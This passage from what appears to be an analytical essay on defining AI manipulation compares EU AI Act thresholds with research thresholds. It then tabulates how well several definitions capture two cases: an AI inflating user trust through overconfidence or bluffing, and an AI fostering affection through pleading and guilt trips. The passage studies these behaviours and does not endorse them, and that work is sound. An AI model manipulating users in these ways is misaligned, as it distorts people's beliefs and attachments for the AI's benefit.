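The high threshold is easier to defend in a law than in a safety test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and few people would want penalties that large for a slightly overconfident chatbot. Researchers can't use the same threshold, because inflicting significant harm on participants would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues therefore look for smaller harms, which could also add up if an AI affects millions of people.

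The verdicts for trust and affection are as follows:

| Definition | Trust | Affection |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Includes too much: any assistant that gains from reliance | Includes too much, and misses pleading learned by imitation |
| Intent | Misses habitual overconfidence; includes honest work done to win trust | Works for pleading; misses attachment caused as a side effect |
| Covertness | Works, if people need to know only what their trust rests on | Misses cases: open pleading and guilt trips |
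| Harm | Needs a new baseline, and misses a bluff that happens to help | Needs a new baseline |
| Any departure from natural evolution | Includes too much, and needs a new baseline | Includes too much, and needs a new baseline |
| Bypassing or subverting reasoning | Works in the looser version | Includes too much or misses cases, depending on how strictly one reads it |
| Incentive, intent and covertness together | Misses habitual overconfidence | Misses cases: open pleading |
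| Bypassed reasoning, a faulty mental state or pressure, with a benefit to the AI | Works, with reliability or the person's evidence as the standard for "faulty" | Works for pressure and false beliefs; misses pleading that gains the AI nothing |
| Article 5 | Misses inflated trust that has not yet distorted behaviour | Misses small harms, and may miss slow ones |
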